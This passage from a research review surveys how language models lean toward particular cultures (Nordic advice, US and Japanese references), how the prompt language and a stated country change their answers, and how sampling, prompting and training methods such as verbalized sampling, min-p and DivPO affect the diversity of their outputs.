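When models choose between pieces of advice, they favor yet another region, the Nordic countries. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among pieces of advice that were each valid in a different group of cultures. Every model chose the Nordic advice most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average was 20.2%, about twice the rate expected by chance.

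Advice from Germanic Europe came second at 12.4%, and sub-Saharan Africa came third at 11.5%. The Middle East and North Africa got 5.8% and Eastern Europe 5.6%. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria came last in *DiSCo*, so models may rarely choose a region's food and pastimes but still choose its advice fairly often. But the two studies used different questions and mostly different models.

Other researchers give models questionnaires designed for people. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each model completed the survey 50 times with no culture specified. The researchers then compared its scores with those of six countries (China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States):

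distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|, summed over the six dimensions

| Model | Closest of the six countries | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | United States | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3 | United States | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 |

The eighth model, Mistral Large, was not close to any of the six, with an average distance of more than 200.

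The United States was the closest country for five of the eight models, but the averages don't show a general Western lean. Across all eight models, the average distance was 128 to the United States, about 141 to Iran, 159 to India and 164 to France. Japan and China were the furthest away. The test covered only six countries, so it can't show whether a model is closer to Sweden, for example, than to the United States. According to Luther and Brown, one or two questions account for most of the differences on each dimension.

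Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used a different questionnaire, with ten questions on topics such as trust, God, national pride and abortion. The answers place a country or model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has one axis from survival to self-expression values and another from traditional to secular-rational values.

Two of the 12 models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion. The other ten were all in the self-expression half, which fits earlier findings that models lean towards Western, English-speaking countries. Their scores on the other axis ranged widely, from −1.7 to 4.0.

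A model's exact position is unreliable. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, as far as the distance between some countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio's numerator combines the variation between repeated answers and the variation between wordings of the instructions, and its denominator is the variation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which makes it risky to claim that one model is more Western than another.

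This objection is weaker against a lean that all the models share. If every model gave nearly the same answer, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be high, however clear the common position was. But the instructions told each model that it was a human being, often an average or typical one, so the shared lean may reflect the models' picture of people rather than the values that guide their advice.

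### Does the language of the training data explain the lean?

The usual explanation is that models learn mostly from English text. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates that English makes up a much larger share of the pretraining data of widely used open models.

Arora and colleagues attribute their results to unbalanced training data but did not test this explanation. The Common Crawl figures that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues list for each language allow a rough check.

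| Culture | Share of selections in *DiSCo* | Local language | Language's share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.2% | English | 44.8% |
| United States | 17.0% | English | 44.8% |
| China | 9.8% | Chinese | 5.2% |
| South Korea | 9.7% | Korean | 0.8% |
| Spain | 9.1% | Spanish | 4.4% |
| Indonesia | 7.4% | Indonesian | 1.0% |
| Greece | 7.1% | Greek | 0.5% |
| West Java | 5.6% | Sundanese | 0.0015% |
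| Algeria | 5.5% | Arabic | 0.7% |
| Assam | 4.7% | Assamese | 0.0025% |
| Ethiopia | 3.0% | Amharic | 0.0033% |
| Northern Nigeria | 3.0% | Hausa | 0.0027% |

The rank correlation between the two shares is 0.87. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because places with a lot of web text also tend to be richer and better known, and English text covers them more fully.

The amount of text in each language cannot explain the lean towards Japan. German and Russian each have a larger share of Common Crawl than Japanese, yet the English answers in Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' study mentioned Germany only 277 times and Russia 57 times. English writing about Japan might matter more than writing in Japanese, but the researchers did not measure this.

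### What does post-training add?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight base models with their post-trained versions on the 1,320 English questions. After post-training, average references to Japan rose from 148 to 341 and to the United States from 299 to 343. Average references to India fell from 146 to 92 and to France from 53 to 23.

They also had intermediate versions of some OLMo models. The base models left more questions unanswered, so the table gives references per 100 answered questions.

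| Model | Country | Base | After SFT | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |

In all three models, the largest changes came with SFT. The base models needed a different prompt, with worked examples, but the difference in prompts probably isn't the main reason for these changes, because the finished models still favoured Japan and the United States when given that prompt.

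However, SFT made the United States dominant in OLMo 2 7B and Japan dominant in OLMo 3 7B, so the content of the fine-tuning examples may matter. Some of OLMo 3's examples came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. The post-trained Qwen2.5 32B refers to Japan about twice as often as to the United States, so OLMo 3 could have learned to favour Japan from the outputs of similar models. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine the fine-tuning data, which would be the obvious next step.

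Post-training can also change which country a model favours. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They measured the preference for China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B went from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 after it, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

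Six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from their maker's country. The three from Western companies moved against China, and three of the four from Chinese companies moved towards it. With so few models, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models may have had preferences that their test did not reveal.

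The evidence doesn't fully support the word "humans" in their title. The experiment compares models before and after post-training, but doesn't separate the effects of the people who wrote or rated the examples from those of company policies or examples written by other models. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites earlier work on groups that are under-represented in alignment data, but this doesn't show that under-representation caused the skew. A direct test would be to train copies of the same base model on judgements from raters in different countries.

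A developer's country doesn't determine every default either. In Bladon and Bent's test, the post-trained Qwen 2.5 7B sided with China more strongly against Japan than against any other country. Yet when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked the same model to choose a place, it chose Japan slightly more often than China. The two DeepSeek models in Luther and Brown's survey were closest to the United States and furthest from China, where their developer is based.

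### Do models work in English internally?

A third proposed cause is that models work internally in English even when the user writes in another language. Associations learned from English text could then shape answers in other languages. None of these studies tested this idea directly. It also explains little about answers to English prompts, because working in English doesn't by itself determine whether a model answers Japan or the United States.

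## Does the answer change with the user's language or country?

The defaults described so far come mostly from English prompts that name no country, and other prompts can change them. GPT-4o gave "orange" as the colour of a pumpkin when asked in Japanese, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use this example to show that a model can fail to give the local answer even when it has learned it.

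A user's language and country usually go together, so researchers have to vary them separately to see which one changes the answer.

| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | "What colour is a pumpkin?" | "I live in Japan. What colour is a pumpkin?" |
| Native language | The same question in Japanese | The same statement and question in Japanese |

Comparing the two rows shows the effect of language, and comparing the two columns shows the effect of the country.

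Veselovsky and colleagues gave seven models questions with one American and one local answer, in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. Most models chose the local answer more often when asked in English with the country stated than when asked in the local language without it. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. The two conditions differ in both language and whether the country is stated, so poor comprehension of the local language could also have contributed to the gap. But the gap was much smaller when the translated prompt began with a single local word, such as a dish or a currency, so comprehension was probably not the main cause.

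### Does a local language bring local answers?

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested this with 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They put the questions to 32 models in 12 languages and calculated

US bias = (share of responses that include the US answer) − (share expected)

Across the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%. The expected share accounts for countries where the US answer is also correct, such as Indonesia, where the legal drinking age is also 21.

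Most of these responses added the American answer to a correct local one. This happened in 17.5% of responses, as when a question in Korean about the international phone code produced the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Only 6.5% gave the US answer alone where it was wrong, as when a question in French about when the constitution was signed produced the date of the American one. Asking in a local language therefore usually gets a local answer, but often with an American one added.

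Post-training increased the US bias in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. It also made models list more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). Models seem to have learned to give several answers, usually by adding the United States.

A user's language can also lead a model to give an answer suited to the wrong country. Answers in Spanish favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. Across languages, models favoured countries with more speakers of the language, though a country with ten times as many speakers had only a slightly higher score.

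Earlier research on Arabic suggested that prompting in a local language isn't enough to get answers that fit the local culture. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 20,368 names, dishes, places and other items associated with Arab or Western culture, along with 628 prompts from Arabic social media posts. Some models suggested alcoholic drinks even when the Arabic prompt mentioned Islamic prayer. In stories, models described characters with Arab names as poor more often than those with Western names.

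For prompts that only an Arab item would fit, Naous and colleagues also calculated how often a model gave a Western item b a higher probability than an Arab item a:

bias(a) = share of comparisons in which P(b) > P(a)

This should be close to zero, but the 16 models often preferred the Western item.

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) repeated the test in both languages and found that the bias was usually lower in English than in Arabic. One reason is that many Arabic names for dishes and places are also ordinary words, such as "makloube", a dish whose name also means "flipped". When Llama 3.3 70B had to find a woman's name in an Arabic text, it found 63% of Arab names and 77% of Western ones. In English, it found more than 99% of both. Some of the apparent preference for Western culture may therefore come from models reading Arabic poorly.

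### Language and country in personal advice

Advice has no correct local answer, so changes in it are harder to judge. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist, giving priority to family and community) to 5 (individualist). With no country given, the average was 4.23 in English and 3.94 in the native language. With a country given, it was 3.71 in English and 3.74 in the native language.

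The next table shows the effects for each model. The first two columns compare each condition with an English prompt that states no country, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The third compares the native language with English when both prompts state the country, in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | Native language, no country | English, country stated | Native language against English, country stated |
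|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.14 (p = 0.017) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 | −0.61 | +0.09 (p = 0.097) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 | −1.21 | +0.14 (p = 0.034) |

The first two columns are hard to interpret because Jeripity Venkata ran the baseline only for the United States. The scoring prompt also named the user's country, so the scores may partly reflect the judges' expectations about that country.

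The third column is a cleaner test of language. Using the native language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, by about the same small amount. But neither result would be significant after a standard correction for running three tests (which requires p below 0.0167), so the difference in direction needs confirmation.

The country's effect is clearest when the language stays the same. In the native language, stating the country lowered the average score by 0.20. The score fell by 0.53 for Mexico and 0.45 for China, but rose by 0.17 for Brazil.

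Overall, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist on a five-point scale than people's answers to the World Values Survey in the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), while for Japan the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers. The conversion from survey answers to the five-point scale looks doubtful. It puts China's average attitude to authority at exactly 1 and Mexico's at exactly 5, as if everyone in each country had given the same extreme answer. For four of the ten dilemmas it puts Japan at 5, so no advice could have scored as more individualist than Japan's survey answers.

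Language can also matter more than country. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 11 open models answered a survey while playing professionals from the United States, Germany or Spain. Their support for consistency across languages hardly changed with the country, but it did change with the language. When the models played medical professionals, support was 84% in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in German. The country in this study was that of the professional the model played, whereas in Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas it was the user's.

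### What if the user only hints at a country?

People rarely say where they are from, but they often leave clues. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote English conversation templates with two slots for such clues and filled them in for ten countries. A French user might mention the shop Fnac.com or give a phone number in the French format. A neutral version replaced the clues with phrases like "an online platform", and an explicit version added "I am from France" to the neutral version. Each conversation ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows, which the model should answer in the user's local units.

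The best models identified the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they used the right units much less often. Instructing the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap in the bigger ones. The gap remained in a small test with translated conversations, even though the language was almost enough to identify the country.

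When there were no clues about the user's country, several models guessed that the user was American and gave prices in dollars, but they mostly used metric units. These defaults don't fit any one user, so a model's guess about the country doesn't reliably predict the rest of its answer.

Miao and colleagues also asked questions without a fixed answer, such as whether a picture showed afternoon or evening, or whether it showed "few" or "some" of an item. The table shows how often the answer differed from the one in the neutral conversation.

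| Model | Two clues | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.9% | 8.6% |

More than nine in ten answers stayed the same, and stating the country did not consistently change more answers than hinting at it. Some of this stability is reasonable, because people in different countries may largely agree about when evening begins. Some of the changes may not be cultural, since the researchers did not measure how often an irrelevant edit to the conversation would change the answer.

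### Does naming a country bring the model closer to it?

Cultural prompting means telling a model which culture to answer from. In their survey of cultural values, Luther and Brown did this with instructions such as "You are an average person from France answering a survey question." The table shows the average distance between the eight models' scores and those of the named country, before and after the instruction.

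| Country named | Distance before | Distance after | Models that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 128 | 112 | 6 of 8 |
| India | 159 | 124 | 6 of 8 |
| Japan | 209 | 169 | 7 of 8 |
| China | 210 | 173 | 6 of 8 |
| Iran | 141 | 146 | 3 of 8 |
| France | 164 | 186 | 3 of 8 |

Naming the country helped in 31 of the 48 cases. It reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, by 4% (GPT-4.1) to 25% (Mistral Large). For Llama 3.1, the total rose by 38%, and the model moved away from every named country except the United States.

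France was the worst case. When told to answer as an average French person, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which had been closer to France before the instruction. When DeepSeek V3.1 was told to answer as an American, its distance from the United States rose from 52 to 98.

### What does a country's name add?

A model could match a country's average and still misrepresent its people. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) used two small open models to simulate respondents to the European Social Survey. The prompts, all in English, described 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries, and the models answered 42 questions as each person.

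Wang first checked whether the simulated answers ranked the countries correctly. When the Qwen model received only a person's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, and richer descriptions did not consistently improve the correlation.

Within a country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real person's, with a median correlation of at most 0.028. A simple statistical model that used five demographic facts reached 0.21. The simulated answers were also only about 60% as spread out as the real ones. In a repeated run, 95% of their variation within countries was random, so the answers of two simulated Bulgarians of different ages and politics would differ mostly by chance.

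Wang concludes that the model's answers reflect a general assumption about the named country, which personal details do not change. That assumption is also not very accurate, since averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries produced less than a third as much error as the model did. Some of the model's errors came from the answer format. When the scale had only numbers, the model ranked countries in almost the reverse of their true order on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Labelling the ends of the scale in words removed most such reversals.

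Both models are small, and survey simulation is a harder task than answering a user. But naming a country can also make ordinary writing less varied. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked models for short stories in four languages, stating the country raised the average similarity between stories from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B. The rise for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, was too small to distinguish from chance. A language model judge also rated the stories as more stereotyped when the prompt stated the country. Steering the model's internal features instead largely avoided this increase in stereotyping.

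### Do answers in different languages converge?

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports that larger and more accurate models give more similar answers across languages, especially in science and mathematics. This consistency is desirable when a question has one right answer, but some models are also consistent on political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh on questions from Swiss popular votes. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages for 97.9% of the votes and Claude for 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral.

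Random yes-or-no answers would agree in all four languages only 12.5% of the time, so even Mistral was fairly consistent. But a model that always voted no would be perfectly consistent. Grok's answers agreed in all four languages 83.3% of the time, and it voted yes on at most 17% of the questions in any language. Yes made up 17% of Mistral's votes in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

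Multiple-choice tests can make answers look more alike across languages than they are. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) compares multiple-choice and short-answer formats for cultural questions in eight languages. Each model's answers were less consistent across languages in the short-answer format.

Researchers have tested longer answers less directly. Davey and colleagues used different prompts in each language, so their results can't show whether a Japanese answer expresses the same idea as a Spanish one. Testing this would require giving a model the same open-ended prompts in every language and comparing the ideas in its answers.

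In the study, the better a model translated into a language, the more its answers in that language resembled each other compared with people's. The gap was smallest in Basque, which was also the only language where two people's answers were more alike than two models'. This is only a correlation, and Basque was the only language in the study with few training resources. If the pattern holds elsewhere, speakers of smaller languages may get more fluent but less varied answers as models improve.

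## What makes the answers more varied again?

The easiest remedies change how software samples from the model, and others change the prompt. The hardest ones change the model itself, so only its developers and others with access to its weights can use them.

### What can temperature recover?

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but this helps only if the alternatives have some probability to begin with. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested how much probability GPT-4o gives the alternatives. They told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, giving one choice per reply. In 200 replies at a temperature of 1, it chose A every time.

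If the scores of the top two tokens differ by d, the odds in favour of the top one at temperature T are

odds = exp(d/T)

Raising the temperature can bring back an alternative that post-training has made unlikely, but not one that post-training has almost eliminated. In Jang and colleagues' tests, d ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. When d is 3.75, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the odds against the alternative from 43 to one to 6.5 to one. When d is 14, the same change lowers the odds from 1.2 million to one to about 1,100 to one, and the model's interface doesn't accept temperatures above 2. Reaching odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17, which would also make many irrelevant tokens likely.

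Jo tested how closely Llama 3.2 1B could match people's answers to American opinion surveys when only the temperature was changed. Jo measured the gap as the distance probability would have to move along the answer scale for the model to match the respondents. The best single temperature reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing in advance how people answered.

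### Models that ignore temperature

For many models, the user can't change the temperature. Parikh repeated the one-word census with a requested temperature of 0, which should make a model give its most probable answer every time. Only 58 of the 105 models became noticeably less varied. The other 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

The census counted 47 models as ignoring the temperature setting but does not explain why. One likely reason is that companies have stopped supporting the setting, as documentation for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash indicates. Another is that the test can miss models that do respond to it. Parikh counted a model as responding if the number of different answers divided by the number of samples fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. Four identical answers score 0.25, the minimum, so a model that scored below 0.30 at a temperature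 of 1 could not pass even if it responded to the setting. Fewer than 47 models may therefore ignore it.

Among the models that did respond, several of the least conformist became much more conventional.

| Model | Surprisal at temperature 1 | Surprisal at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 bits | 1.83 bits |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 bits | 2.03 bits |
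| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 bits | 0.94 bits |

WizardLM-2 went from one of the least conformist models to the most conformist. Its most probable answers are as ordinary as any other model's, and its variety comes from random sampling.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p is a sampling method that discards every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1, min-p discards tokens below 9% when the top token has a probability of 90%, but only those below 2% when the top token has a probability of 20%. This is meant to remove the nonsense that a high temperature lets in, so that users can raise the temperature further. Any added variety would come from the higher temperature, since discarding tokens can't add variety by itself.

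Jiang and colleagues tried the sampling method min-p in the Artificial Hivemind study and found that it only slightly reduced extreme repetition. They concluded that developers need to address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, especially if that method doesn't increase diversity.

Their evidence comes from human ratings that min-p's inventors collected. According to an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, the inventors left out a third of the scores from their first study, and the full data show no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The inventors then ran a second study and read it as confirming the benefit, but the reanalysis again found none. Even if min-p doesn't help, that doesn't show that training has to change.

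### Does turning off reasoning help?

Many recent models reason before they answer, and some let the user turn the reasoning off. In the census, turning it off made 22 of 25 such models less conventional. Their average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, which makes a typical answer about one and a half times as rare.

Karouzos and colleagues found almost no such benefit in OLMo 3 Think. They made the model skip its reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Embedding diversity stayed about the same on nearly every task and at every training stage. The largest reported gain was 0.046, for stories, which was about a seventh of what post-training had removed. Without the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and 32% on the HumanEval programming test, while a judge's preference for the stories fell by only 4%.

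These results are compatible because Parikh compared each model's answers with those of other models, while Karouzos and colleagues compared answers from the same model. The models also differ, since developers train hybrid models to answer with or without reasoning, whereas Think normally reasons every time. Turning reasoning off may therefore lead a hybrid model to give a less common one-word answer, but it is unlikely to make stories much more varied.

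### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed that raters' typicality bias contributes to mode collapse. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user takes three steps:

1. Ask for five jokes, each with an estimate of its probability. The prompt tells the model to sample from the full range of possible answers, or only from answers with a probability below, say, 10%.
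2. Read the list as a rough description of the jokes the model could have told.
3. Draw one joke from the list, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

Models are bad at choosing randomly, so it is better to let software or a die make the final choice. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies. Walking the model through a sampling procedure barely helped, because the procedure needs a random number, which the model still has to make up.

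Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories and jokes, generating 30 answers per prompt in batches of five. Measured by embedding distance, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. When the task was to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye", direct requests repeatedly produced stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, the subjects included a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

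Verbalized sampling also recovered some of the variety that post-training seemed to have removed. On the poem task, the base model behind the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had a diversity score of 45.4%. After SFT and DPO, the score was 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic method lowered the quality of the answers, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less in larger models. Two other versions, in which the model reasons first or produces several batches of answers in one conversation, improved quality in the larger models.

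### Does asking for probabilities matter?

A request for five jokes will probably produce five different ones, even if it doesn't ask for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested asking for a list without probabilities. People rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
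| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounted for 93% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so the rest of the prompt seems to matter more in longer writing. The full prompt also tells the model to sample at random, so the gain may not come from the probabilities.

An independent comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found that verbalized sampling did worse than an ordinary request for all the answers on simple questions with short answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, the ordinary request covered 89.8% of the range of possible answers, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 68.6%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 88.6% and 79.2%.

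The stated probabilities are more useful for estimating how a population would answer. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as 100 different people, then compared its answers with a real survey. On average, 46% of the probability would have had to move to other options to match the survey. When they asked the model what percentage of people would choose each option, the error fell to 22%. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that direct estimates also tended to be closer to human data on its tasks, except in models trained to imitate human behaviour.

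Asking a model once for a distribution of answers can produce far more variety than asking it repeatedly for a single answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), one request for a distribution of travel destinations produced 34 or 35 destinations, with the same entropy as 16 to 19 equally common ones. Repeated requests for a single destination produced almost no variety.

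### More variety in the numbers than in the tasks

The strictest test of verbalized sampling compares it with material written by professionals. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models write mathematics problems for 20 units of a school curriculum, then compared them with 1,477 problems from the curriculum itself. The table shows results for three of the models; lower scores mean more variety.

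| Source of the problems | Overlap in wording (self-BLEU) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum authors | 0.394 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2, direct request | 0.852 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling | 0.516 | 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct request | 0.803 | 0.536 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, verbalized sampling | 0.462 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct request | 0.771 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verbalized sampling | 0.870 | 0.430 |

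Gemini's problems became as varied as the curriculum's when measured by embeddings, but the kinds of task remained less varied. About 49% of the curriculum's problems ask students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems after a direct request. Verbalized sampling and a similar prompt that asked for "diverse instructional values" reduced the models' share only to 64%. Problems that ask students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained very rare.

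Much of the new variety came from names and numbers. When Tan and colleagues replaced these with placeholders, the two larger commercial models lost between 25% and 51% of their gain in wording variety. Students working through these problems would see many new numbers but do much the same kind of work each time.

### Rewording the request

A user who wants only one answer can simply ask for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of doing this on their 12 metaphor topics and 15 models, with 50 answers per model for each topic and wording. The requests asked for:

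- a "creative" metaphor
- an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- a metaphor inspired by an unexpected domain
- a metaphor by a poet known for startling imagery
- a metaphor different from the one most language models would produce

All five wordings spread the embeddings out. The poet wording did best on effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. Effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models pooled together. Longer answers don't explain the increase, because the wording with the largest gain also produced the shortest answers.

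The effect on ideas was smaller. Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers to the original wording and the strongest rewordings by main idea. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but with only 12 topics, this increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of answers that Fable 5 could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. These answers could contain original ideas or vague ones, so the count may have missed some new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not test whether readers liked the new metaphors. The experiment shows that a few extra words make the usual metaphor less dominant, but not that they produce many more good metaphors.

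### Why "an unusual fruit" is so often a durian

Asking for something unusual can replace one standard answer with another. For an earlier version of the census, Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit". Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. The models named 12 different fruits, compared with four when asked for any fruit, but the top three still accounted for 84% of the answers.

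Asking a model for an "unusual" fruit changes the question, and the model has learned a separate distribution for each question, whereas raising the temperature flattens the distribution for the original question. Text about unusual fruits has its own stock examples, so the new distribution has its own mode. Jang and colleagues saw the same effect with numbers. When they told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its replies.

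Adding "unusual" to a request for a fruit gets one person a less common answer than apple, but if everyone adds it, nearly half of them get durian. A better approach is to change the request each time. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the phrasing of five open-ended survey tasks for four small models, which multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

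### Rewarding rare good answers

Developers can also try to prevent the narrowing during training. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA, short for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. It follows from their analysis of the KL penalty, which showed that a rare answer can catch up with a common one only if it earns more. MARA takes a good answer z that the reference model often gives and uses it as an anchor. Every other answer y that is good enough then receives the reward

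R′(y) = R(z) + β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

MARA gives a larger bonus to rarer answers, but only if they are good enough. In the earlier example of a problem with two correct methods, the reference model used A three times as often as B. If β is 0.1, MARA raises the reward for B from 1 to 1 + 0.1 ln 3, or 1.11. The best possible distribution then gives each method half of the probability, instead of 75% to A and 25% to B.

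In experiments with language models and a model that designs molecules, GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality. But the formula has two weaknesses. It equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea that the model can phrase in 35 good ways would still be five times as likely as an idea it can phrase in seven. It also gives a bonus to any rare answer that the reward model overrates, which could encourage the answers that a KL penalty is meant to prevent.

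*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which pairs of answers the model learns from. The method, DivPO, collects several answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It marks the most unusual answer that scores well enough as preferred and the least unusual answer that scores badly as rejected, then trains the model on the pair as in DPO. If a model wrote eight good metaphors about rivers, one good metaphor about a pickpocket and several dull ones about rivers, DivPO would train it to prefer the pickpocket metaphor to one of the dull river metaphors. According to Tan and colleagues, the method has improved diversity in creative writing and in descriptions of imaginary people.

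DARLING, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), rewards both diversity and quality during reinforcement learning. A classifier identifies which answers to a prompt have the same meaning, and the method multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the others. An unusual answer with a quality score of zero therefore gets no reward.

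After training on 10,000 real user requests, models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters scored higher on both quality and diversity than versions trained with ordinary GRPO. The advantage held when the researchers varied the temperature. This is the best evidence that answers can become more varied without getting worse. But the quality scores came from AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which a language model compares answers, so they don't show that people would prefer the results.

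*Beyond Mode Collapse* takes a related approach to reasoning problems. Its method, DMPO, samples a group of solutions, constructs a target distribution over them, and trains the model toward that target by minimizing an approximate forward KL divergence. A forward KL penalty would use the reference model as the target instead.

### Training on people's answers

If people's answers are more varied, training a model to reproduce them seems an obvious solution. Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the percentage of people who gave each answer, rather than on one correct answer per question. The training minimized

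L = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

where P(y) is the share of people who gave answer y and Q(y) is the model's probability. This is lowest when the two distributions match.

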